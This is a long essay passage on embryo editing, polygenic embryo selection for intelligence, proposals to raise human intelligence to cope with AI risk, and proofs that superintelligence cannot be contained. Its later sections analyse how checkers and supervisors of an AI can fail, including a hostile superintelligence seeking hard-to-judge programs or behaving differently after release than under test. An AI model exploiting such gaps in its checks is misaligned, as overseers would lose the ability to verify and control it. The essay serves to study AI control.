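In 2025 three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering developing embryo editing for pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie attributed the closure to "co-founder conflict", not to regulators or the state of the science, and soon launched a successor, Origin Genomics.

Origin tests whether its editors can correct disease-causing mutations in stem cells taken from donated embryos. Some of the editors it tests in other kinds of cells were designed with the help of AI. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* reports that Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to drop the rider. She says her only aim is to help people have healthy children. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no part in the company.

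Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that draws on reports in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent*. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering trials.

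Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doesn't believe the companies are being honest and thinks their real business is improving babies. The people they associate with give his suspicion some basis. In June 2025, scientists, entrepreneurs and investors met in Berkeley to discuss engineering smarter and stronger people as well as preventing disease, according to Undark. The meeting doesn't show what any particular firm intends, but a method that safely changed one DNA letter for a family with a genetic disease would work just as well for a healthy family.

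The medical case for editing is also narrower than it first appears, because clinics can already test embryos and choose a healthy one. NPR spoke to Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have invested in Origin and given it three embryos. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. Each of the couple's embryos has a 50% chance of not inheriting the mutation, so if they produced five, the chance that all five had it would be 1 in 32. The Ezras did get an embryo without the mutation, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. For a couple like them, editing would mainly increase the number of embryos they could use. It would be essential only for rarer couples, such as two people with sickle cell disease, whose embryos would all inherit it.

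### How well has the ban worked?

Nobody has announced another gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's three. He Jiankui lost his job and was imprisoned. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but he held back after his country's health ministry called it premature. Origin is trying to get the American rule changed, which suggests that it takes the rule seriously.

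A lack of announcements doesn't prove that there have been no further births of gene-edited babies, which weakens the optimistic reading. The system found He's work only after the twins were born, even though he wanted fame and had registered the trial and prepared videos. A private clinic with rich customers and no scientific ambitions would not register a trial or prepare videos. The ban has also faced little pressure so far, because the tools were poor and there was little money to be made by breaking it.

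Going abroad has a precedent. The New York fertility doctor John Zhang helped a woman avoid passing on a disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, by moving her DNA into a donor's egg. Like gene editing, this makes a heritable change. His team transferred the embryo in Mexico, where Zhang said there were no rules, and a boy was born in April 2016. The rider now also blocks trials of this technique in the United States, and in 2017 the FDA warned Zhang to stop marketing it. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

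A blanket refusal may make this worse. While the rider stands, the FDA can't examine a careful proposal or tell a company what evidence it would need, so a firm that wants a regulator's decision has to seek one in another country. Lifting the rider would give American officials more control over the first trial, but would also make that trial more likely. That could be a reasonable trade if the main worry is reckless clinics abroad, but not for someone who thinks the technology shouldn't be used at all.

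Still, an imperfect ban can do a lot of good here. One illegal clinic might harm a few children and some of their descendants, which would be terrible for them but would not threaten civilisation. If the ban stops 99 clinics out of 100, it prevents about 99% of the harm. Bostrom's surveillance network had to do far better than that, because a single person with the right pathogen could kill billions. This ban's success is therefore poor evidence that a similar ban could contain a technology that might destroy civilisation the first time someone broke the rules.

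### Newman's objection

The cell biologist Stuart Newman, a long-standing critic of human genetic engineering, argues that even with more accurate tools, nobody can establish that an edit is safe until people have grown up with it, because a gene's effect depends on the rest of the genome and on how the body develops. The first such people would be subjects in an experiment they never agreed to join. Researchers would have to follow them into old age, and then follow their children.

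Supporters of editing reply that a lot of testing can come first. Scientists can edit monkeys, raise them and breed from them. Such work would catch gross failures, but DNA repair differs between species, and a fault that appears in a person at 60 may never appear in an animal that lives to 30. Experiments on human embryos avoid the differences between species, but they usually end by the fourteenth day, long before there is a brain or an immune system to examine.

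Computer models can predict where an editor might change the wrong part of the genome, and they will probably improve. But the Columbia team found heavily edited sites that differed from the guide by as many as four letters, and studies that rely on prediction alone commonly check only sites that differ by three or fewer. Sequencing the whole genome of stem cells from edited embryos is more thorough, although the sequenced cells can't become the child. *Human 8-cell embryos enable efficient induction of disease-preventive mutations without off-target effect* reports using this method with another base editor and finding no sign of edits in the wrong place.

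A better reply is to limit which edits are allowed. Jerabek and colleagues cite a National Academies report that recommends introducing only natural, common variants. Millions of people already live with such a variant, so doctors would know a good deal about its effects before using it. Neither of the Columbia edits would qualify. This limit would not address accidental changes, which differ in each embryo and have no such record of their effects in people.

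Supporters would also start with severe diseases, where parents and doctors accept much larger unknowns. Accepting them is plainly right for a child who is already dying. It is harder to justify for an embryo, because the parents could use a different embryo, or a donor's egg or sperm, and have a child without the disease or the risks of editing. The argument is strongest for couples who can't have a healthy child who is genetically theirs any other way, but there are so few of them that evidence would build up slowly. Even if the first 100 children were all healthy, we could only be 95% confident that editing seriously harms fewer than about 3% of children.

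Newman is right that the first birth would be an experiment. The first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, was also an experiment, and more than ten million have followed. Britain has since gone further by licensing mitochondrial donation, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born from it. Newman's objection shows that safety cannot be guaranteed, but no new treatment has ever had that guarantee. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the child stands to gain.

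The replies start to fail for enhancement because a healthy embryo stands to gain much less, and an error would harm a child who would otherwise have been fine. Editing for a trait such as intelligence would also involve many genes. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of causing a serious fault, a child with a hundred edits would have a 63% chance of at least one serious fault.

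## Raising human intelligence to cope with advanced AI

Nobody can yet edit an embryo to produce a much smarter child, but some of the people most afraid of superintelligence think humanity will need such children. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a treaty that shuts AI down, and The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* quotes him calling anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". He doesn't think a delay alone would be enough, and he would use it to produce better researchers. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work on alignment would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and then kill everyone.

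In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think people enhanced to "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own blind spots and get alignment right on the first critical try. They also describe humans as "pre-aligned". People share basic motives, can usually follow one another's reasoning and have some chance of telling a kind genius from a ruthless one. If the enhanced people couldn't solve alignment, they might still design better treaties, or speed up science and medicine so much that nobody had a good reason to rush towards superintelligence.

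Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has developed the proposal in most detail. In the discussion under his post *New cause area* (2026), he says he spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and concluded that putting more resources into it barely helps at the moment. He now promotes human intelligence amplification, which means making living people more intelligent or raising the expected intelligence of future people. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. He expects these gains to come from reprogenetics, technologies that let parents influence which genes their children inherit.

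### What embryo selection can do now

Companies already sell embryo selection, one form of reprogenetics for intelligence. A couple having IVF often ends up with several embryos. The company reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, a sum of many small genetic effects, and the parents can ask the clinic to transfer the embryo with the highest score. Nobody alters any DNA, so the American rider against embryo editing doesn't apply. But parents can choose only among the combinations of genes that arose by chance in their embryos.

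A simple formula approximates the average gain over picking one of the embryos at random:

gain in IQ points = E(*n*) × 15 × *r* / √2

E(*n*) is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. We divide by √2 because the genetic variance among a couple's embryos is about half that of the general population, which makes the standard deviation of their scores about 1/√2 as large.

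With ten embryos and an *r* of 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.3 / 1.41, or about 4.9 points. Another ten embryos would add only about one point, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

*Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates a gain of about 2.5 IQ points for a typical IVF cycle. *Embryo selection*, by the independent writer Gwern, estimates about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic predictor available in 2016, and a maximum of about 9 from common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which is sceptical of the industry, estimates 6 by simulation. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, launched new models in September 2026 and claims about 7, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Most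 of the disagreement comes from different values of *r*, which we can calculate from each estimate by solving the formula for *r*.

| Estimate | Embryos | Gain over an average embryo | *r* that gives this gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, best score of 2016 | 10 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 5 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 10 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 10 | 7 | 0.43 |
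| Gwern, upper limit for common variants | 10 | 9 | 0.55 |

Nucleus advertises 14 points, not 7, because it compares the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest. Parents who skipped the test would not deliberately choose the lowest, so 7 is the fairer figure.

The correlation also has to come from comparisons between siblings. Among strangers, a score partly reflects family background, since parents who pass on high-scoring genes may also provide richer or more educated homes. This part of its predictive power doesn't help in choosing between two embryos who would grow up in the same home. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a study that tested this on twins from age 7 to 26. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families, according to *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between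 Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*. If that means half of the variance explained, a score with an *r* of 0.42 among strangers would fall to 0.30 among siblings. Nucleus does use a sibling figure. It says its score explains about 19% of the variance, which makes *r* about 0.44, after adjusting upwards for the unreliability of the reasoning test.

Even an accurate average gain is a poor guide to a particular child's IQ, because children with the same score vary widely in IQ. At an *r* of 0.3, the top embryo of ten would grow up to be more intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling only about 64% of the time. *Science fictions* reports that when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average, more than the whole gain from selection.

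The market is growing anyway. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a woman who paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, mainly to improve her chances of a healthy baby. A competitor, Herasight, claims a gain of 6 to 9 points and calls Nucleus's predictions misleading, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. A week before the September launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The main American society for fertility doctors says clinics should not use polygenic screening at all for now.

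### From 5 points to 50

At the accuracy Nucleus claims, a couple would need roughly ten billion embryos for the best one to score 30 points above average. Benson-Tilsen is therefore counting on methods that researchers have not yet developed. Laboratories would learn to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, and could then repeat the selection. In one version, they would turn cells from the best embryo into new eggs or sperm, make more embryos and choose again. At five points a round, a gain of 30 to 50 points would take six to ten rounds, or more as the embryos became more alike. He guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might make this technically possible within five or ten years.

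On a normal curve, about 3 children in 100,000 have an IQ above 160. Raising the average by 5 points would increase that to about 12, while raising it by 40 would increase it to about 9,000. Yudkowsky's plan needs people with IQs above 160, and current embryo selection would produce hardly any.

Benson-Tilsen argues that developers needn't wait for test children to grow up, because billions of living people already provide evidence about what the genes do. A commenter on his 2026 *FAQ* about timing replies that geneticists have measured small effects one at a time. Nobody knows whether the effects still add up when one child has a great many of them, and side effects could take decades to appear. The commenter has a point, because there is least evidence about the very high IQs Benson-Tilsen wants to reach. About 1 person in 44 has an IQ at least 30 points above average, but only 1 in 2,300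 is at least 50 points above, and far fewer have genes that alone would predict an IQ that high. Newman's objection to gene editing also applies, since the first such child would be an experiment.

### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

Benson-Tilsen wrote out the arguments on both sides. His case in favour, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, relies heavily on the idea, familiar from Persson and Savulescu, that doing harm is easier than doing good. He thinks it takes less understanding to build an AI that causes havoc than one that does what people want. People trying to build a powerful AI can also learn from a long series of failures, while those trying to make the first superintelligence safe may get only one attempt and so have to work out the answer in advance. If he is right, extra brainpower should help the second group more.

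He also expects cleverer societies to be better at stopping reckless people. Most people don't want anyone to build an AI that might kill them, and a large majority can usually restrain a small minority. Raising everyone's intelligence would help the majority do this, but raising only a few people's might help those few evade restraint. He hopes that cleverer AI researchers would understand the danger and stop. This is harder to believe, since many brilliant people already work at AI companies, and he admits that very clever people can deceive themselves.

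He compiled most of the arguments against raising human intelligence himself, and he says some of them make him seriously hesitate. Smarter people would probably speed up AI research, especially theoretical research, which depends on difficult new ideas and needs little equipment. Regulation depends much more on explaining the danger to people, negotiating and waiting for officials to decide. Most of the voters and officials would be people already alive, who would get little or no enhancement.

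A small difference in speed could matter a great deal. Suppose superhuman AI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement makes AI research 20% faster, the AI arrives in 25 years, and alignment research has to be 60% faster to produce a solution by then. If both are 60% faster, the AI arrives in about 19 years and the solution in 25, which is still too late.

Benson-Tilsen suspects that AI research would gain more than alignment research. AI researchers can try many things at once and quickly see what works, so many fairly clever people can contribute. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, and each must understand why earlier ideas failed before looking for a new one. He therefore thinks alignment benefits mainly from a few extraordinary people. This counts against the embryo selection now on sale, which would make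 many children slightly cleverer but very few extraordinary. If he is right about how the two fields work, the weak version of his proposal could slightly increase the danger, and only the strong version has much chance of reducing it.

The other serious worry is that intelligence may not bring wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child could do disastrous harm unless it also gained an adult's self-control. One commenter assumes an IQ of 145 and points out that millions of people are cleverer than that, but almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is only weak evidence, since most of those people have other careers and some may have good reasons to disagree about the risk. Benson-Tilsen says he is still thinking about how much amplification would improve strategic judgment. He guesses that amplification will be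 very valuable anyway, and that it will also be important to influence other traits, for instance through good parenting.

Where such traits can't easily be influenced, his plan is to enhance many people and hope that some turn out wise by chance. If 1 person in 100 has the necessary judgment, whatever their IQ, the 9,000 people above 160 in the earlier example would include about 90 who have it. That might be enough to transform alignment research. But about 8,900 equally intelligent people would lack that judgment, and some of them would presumably work on more powerful AI.

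Even so, a brilliant person is much less dangerous than a superintelligent machine would be. Someone with an IQ of 180 still has to sleep, can't make a thousand copies of themselves overnight and can go to prison. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable case for preferring the risks such people pose. It is harder to say whether these people would end up building a superintelligent machine.

### The reversal test

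Benson-Tilsen also argues, more briefly, that raising human intelligence would probably reduce the risk from AI. He reasons that lowering it wouldn't reduce the risk, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our present level were the safest.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose asking people who object to increasing something whether they would favour decreasing it. Anyone who objects to both has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, they may have status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave students mugs or chocolate bars at random and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, though roughly half should have preferred the other item.

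Bostrom and Ord accept that people who oppose a change can sometimes pass the reversal test. Evolution may have already found the best level of a trait, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The drawbacks of making the change may be too great, or the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Some people may think we have no duty to create better-off people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord find none of these replies convincing as objections to safe cognitive enhancement. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, thinks opponents can meet the burden of proof and that the test applies more narrowly than Bostrom and Ord claim.

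The test is even weaker when the only question is the risk from AI. A critic who fears faster AI research can answer yes to Benson-Tilsen's opening question, because a species unable to design a computer chip would never build a superintelligence, and less able researchers would take longer to build one. Lowering everyone's intelligence would be a terrible policy for other reasons. But this critic doesn't believe that the present level is the safest, and so doesn't have to explain why it would happen to be.

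The drawbacks of the transition also matter more here. Bostrom and Ord reply that these are temporary while the benefit of enhancement is permanent, but if superintelligence arrives during the transition, nobody may be left to enjoy the benefit. Benson-Tilsen's own list includes the possibility that a sudden new group of much cleverer people would unsettle laws and institutions just when the world needed them to control AI. A gain of 50 IQ points is also more than three standard deviations, and Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one.

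Their "double reversal test" is harder to answer. They imagine a poison in the water supply that damages everyone's brain, and a gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. If people should welcome the higher intelligence then, it is hard to see why they should refuse it when there was never any poison.

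One real example is lead, which harms children's brains. A commenter on *New cause area* says that a charity, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. Hardly anyone objects that the children might grow up to work on AI. A critic could reply that removing lead is worthwhile for its health benefits alone and produces few world-class geniuses. That is fair, but the critic is then objecting to large gains at the top, not to higher intelligence as such.

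### A child born in 2027

If parents select an embryo early in 2027, the child will be born that year and turn 25 in 2052. Benson-Tilsen thinks some enhanced people could contribute sooner, since the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work at about 20. But selection would give this child only about five extra IQ points. If a well-funded project started now and took five to ten years to develop the strong methods, the first children to benefit would turn 25 around 2057 to 2062. One commenter expects developers to wait until a mildly modified generation has grown up, and guesses that it will take about 50 years.

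AI is advancing much faster than that. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and did a growing share of the leading companies' research. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" against the danger if AGI (artificial general intelligence) comes within 15 years. By AGI he means an AI that can improve itself and is likely to take over the world soon afterwards.

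He replies that nobody should be very confident about the date. In his view, today's systems acquired most of their abilities by imitating what people had written and done. They still need far more examples than a person does to learn something, and he thinks they are much worse at inventing good new concepts. He doubts that help with coding will speed up the research that matters most. AI systems' mathematical results this year make his claim about new concepts harder to defend. They don't refute it, because computers can check proofs, and developers can train systems much more easily on problems with checkable answers than on the open-ended thinking he has in mind.

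If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 25 years is 0.95^25, or 28%. At 10% a year it is 7%, and at 20% it is 0.4%. A child born in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052, which is probably too late at any of these rates.

Benson-Tilsen argues that even a small chance of preventing extinction is worth a lot. In his example, an effort makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, which helps if AGI would have arrived between those dates. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, the probability that it would have is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5%. At a yearly chance of 10%, the probability is about 1%, which he still considers very valuable, and at 20% it is about 0.01%. The calculation assumes that enhanced people would definitely succeed and that an earlier AGI would definitely kill everyone. If enhanced people had only a one in five chance of success,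 the 5% would become 1%.

Governments could also delay AGI, and Benson-Tilsen's top priority is to persuade them to. He says that bringing the solution forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. He also thinks a pause needs a purpose, which enhancement provides. But if the pause began in 2030 and had to continue until the first strongly enhanced people were 25, it would last about 30 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks governments could probably ban huge training runs, which need visible data centres, but not theoretical research on ordinary computers, which is the research he expects enhanced people to speed up most. The longer the pause lasted, the more enhanced people there would be, and some of them could end it.

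Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop his own work and join if someone launched an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult enhancement to take decades, because nobody knows how to make an adult much more intelligent. Each experiment could take months or years, and researchers can't use animals to test whether a treatment improves abstract human reasoning. An adult's brain is also somewhat less flexible than a child's, and it is difficult to get drugs, cells or electrodes into it on a large scale. Reprogenetics has the further advantage that many parents would pay for a healthier child, and the same technology could be used to raise intelligence.

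### Who would get it

Embryo screening costs about $10,000 on top of IVF, so it will go mostly to wealthy parents. Even free screening would offer some families less than others, because scores developed with data from one ancestry group work less well for other groups. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings of European ancestry. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, complains that the companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A commenter on *New cause area* imagines that Bulgaria embraces enhancement while Romania bans it, and expects Bulgarians to start treating Romanians as inferiors.

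In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, argued that governments should make safe enhancements available to everyone and pay for people who can't afford them. This would deal with the most obvious unfairness. It would also suit Benson-Tilsen, whose hope that the majority will restrain a reckless minority depends on wide access. Benson-Tilsen rejects enhancing only good people as unworkable and morally fraught.

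A public programme would be expensive, at least at first. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so screening for all of them at $10,000 each would cost $36 billion a year. IVF would cost more, and it involves hormones and minor surgery that many women would rather avoid. Many parents wouldn't want the service. Benson-Tilsen puts public support for using reprogenetics to increase intelligence at about 30%. If 30% of parents used it and gained 5 points for their children, the average IQ of the new generation would rise by 1.5 points. The other children would still be at a disadvantage, but because of their parents' choice rather than their parents' income. One country's health service also couldn't help children in another.

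Public provision would matter most at the beginning. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first parents to use strong methods may be unusually reckless, overconfident or keen on technology, and may pass these attitudes on. Their children could form a close-knit group that is too sure of its own judgment and attractive to AI companies looking for talent. Early public funding would bring in a wider range of families, but the procedure would be experimental and voluntary, so cautious parents would probably still wait.

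Another commenter suggests offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement. Like Gordon and Ragonese's similar plan, this can't start until someone develops a moral enhancement that works.

Government funding also raises fears of eugenics, the movement whose followers in power decided which traits were good and who should have children. A health service that pays for embryo selection has to decide which traits to cover. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to choose without pressure, and suggests having outside auditors check that companies don't push parents towards particular genes. One of his critics answers that he won't be in charge of how the technology is used, because voters will decide that in democracies and rulers will decide it in dictatorships.

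## Proofs that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and what they show

Yudkowsky wants cleverer people because he thinks alignment is too hard for today's researchers. Some computer scientists doubt that cleverness would help, because they think they can prove that nobody could control a superintelligence. If they are right, the risks could not be managed even in principle.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

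A program that counts to a hundred eventually stops, or "halts", while one that keeps adding 1 forever does not. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt.

Suppose someone wrote a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "halts", the program loops forever, and if the verdict is "runs forever", it stops at once. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program still going after a year might stop tomorrow.

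Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can always tell which are which. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever output the number 7. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

### From halting to harm

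Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. A journal published the paper in 2021. It generously assumes that somebody has already defined harm perfectly in a programming language. Suppose there were also a procedure, called Harm, that could take any program and input and always work out in finite time whether running them would harm people. The proof that Harm can't exist has four steps:

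1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful second stage only if T halts on I. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts.
4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

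The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to phone apps. Nobody can write a checker that is right about every possible app, yet people use their phones every day. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, and say we are confident "for all practical purposes" that our phones won't start a nuclear war. Their doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it.

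"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends its proof from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the world, and that it has at least one way to harm people. Such a machine could run HaltHarm. But a machine that can carry out any computation can't necessarily act on every result. If its only connection to the world is a lamp, the worst it can do is switch on the lamp, and we can know that without solving the halting problem. A useful superintelligence would need far more than a lamp, so the danger remains, but it depends on what the machine is connected to and what it tends to do. The proof doesn't cover either of these.

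The theorem also doesn't rule out solving individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues compare their problem to the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No general method can identify them. The 2016 paper reports that of roughly 17 trillion possible programs with five states, about 40 remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration that included many amateurs solved the last of them, and a computer checked the proof.

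### What a cautious checker costs

The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. A checker that rejects any program it can't confirm is harmless might never let a harmful one through, but it would also block some harmless ones.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs before they run and must stop any that would ever open a safe. By running programs and watching, the gatekeeper will eventually catch every one that opens it, but no finite set of rules can clear every program that never does. One example program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. When he wrote, mathematicians had found no such number below 4 × 10^18 but had not proved that none exists. A cautious gatekeeper would therefore have to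 refuse this program, although it is probably harmless.

He also proves that any reliable rulebook fails to approve infinitely many harmless programs, including one about as long as the rulebook. That program searches for a proof that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable rulebook therefore can't approve it, so the program never finds a proof and never opens the safe.

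Ordinary programs are seldom this hard to judge. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. His cautious methods classified 98.2% of them, all correctly. But these programs are tiny, and crude methods do worse as programs grow. In a separate test on small models of machines, he rejected any model that contained the forbidden action at all. This rule accepted 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five. A hostile superintelligence could also search for programs that are hard to judge.

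Programmers already put up with a checker like this. Linux lets them run small add-ons inside the core of the operating system only if a verifier can show that the add-ons are safe, and programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code to pass.

### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states. If it runs for that many steps without new input, it must repeat an earlier state and then loop forever. A checker could therefore determine whether a program halts by running it for 2^*m* steps.

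Checking a program this way would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second, even if the program had only 100 bits of memory. A phone has billions of bits. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can do much better in the worst case, and that the checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

A shorter time limit makes the problem manageable. To find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sealed test environment. Any quicker method must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. The test must give the program the same inputs as the real world would, since it might otherwise behave differently after release.

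### Building from proven parts

Another reply is that developers don't have to judge an arbitrary AI, because they can design one to have the properties they want. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose starting with components that have proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They would also design the AI so that it always halts, and have a "judge" function accept or reject each output. The system would replace any rejected output with a preset safe answer.

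This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but it makes the system slower, and less useful whenever it falls back on the stock answer. The guarantee weakens when developers turn the AI into an agent by feeding its outputs back in as inputs. A series of acceptable outputs could add up to an unacceptable plan, and the process might never end. Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the number of steps, which would also limit the AI's ability to do long tasks. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make an AI aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

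Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a certificate for one fixed design is useless once the system rewrites itself. He proves that no procedure can always tell whether the next rewrite will preserve a safety property. Appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve this, because somebody would have to check the supervisor. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing in any important way, and he doesn't count such a system as general.

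That conclusion is too strong, because the proof again concerns a procedure that must be right about every case. Developers could allow only rewrites that come with a proof that they preserve the safety property. The system could still improve, though it would miss many good changes and might fall behind a less careful rival. Gumbau Mezquita is right that each safeguard gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

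### What the Riemann proof adds

A checker doesn't have to be as clever as the system it checks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Other people certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

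They could do this because the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of code, the kernel, checks each step by applying basic rules of logic, which takes no mathematical insight. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the verifiers used several independent checkers, two of which have been proven never to accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. The same precaution would make sense with anything a superintelligence produced.

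The verifiers also had to make sure that Claude and Alpöge had proved the right theorem. Menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that code can run without errors and still prove a weakened version of the claim. The verifiers already had an exact statement to check against, because a project described in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Lean's mathematical library more than a year before anyone had a proof.

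### Why "harms no one" is different

Nobody has written a comparable statement of "this system will harm no one". A vaccination campaign that saves a million lives may kill a few people, and a better product may bankrupt a competitor. A rule against all harm would forbid both, and any exceptions would have to be as exact as the rule. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

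An AI can't work out the definition just by watching people, either. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Somebody has to supply extra assumptions, and those could be wrong.

A proof of harmlessness would also need a model of the world. If an AI sends a DNA sequence to a laboratory, for example, whether anyone dies depends on biology and on what the staff do next. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb could have proved every step of their calculation and still been wrong, because they started from a false assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming a perfect definition of harm, and Pérez-Acle says his forbidden action is not a model of harm.

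Narrower promises can be exact. For example, engineers can prove that a pump's software will never make it deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon's cloud business proves security properties of Cedar, its language for writing rules about who may access what, and then tests the working software against the proven model. Pérez-Acle advises designers to require observable actions, such as publishing a signed approval before the system acts, because a finite record can confirm them.

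In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a similar approach for powerful AI, called "guaranteed safe AI". Developers would supply a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and an exact statement of what the AI may do to it. A checker would confirm that the AI's actions met the requirement, or at least that the chance of a violation was low enough. This seems promising for something like a power grid, where engineers understand the physics well. It is much harder to see how it would work for an AI that advises a government, since nobody has a reliable model of how ministers will respond to advice.

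We could accept only the kinds of output that a checker can verify, such as proofs and some software. Such output would still be very valuable, but we would lose the open-ended advice and research that are much of the reason for wanting a superintelligence.

### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

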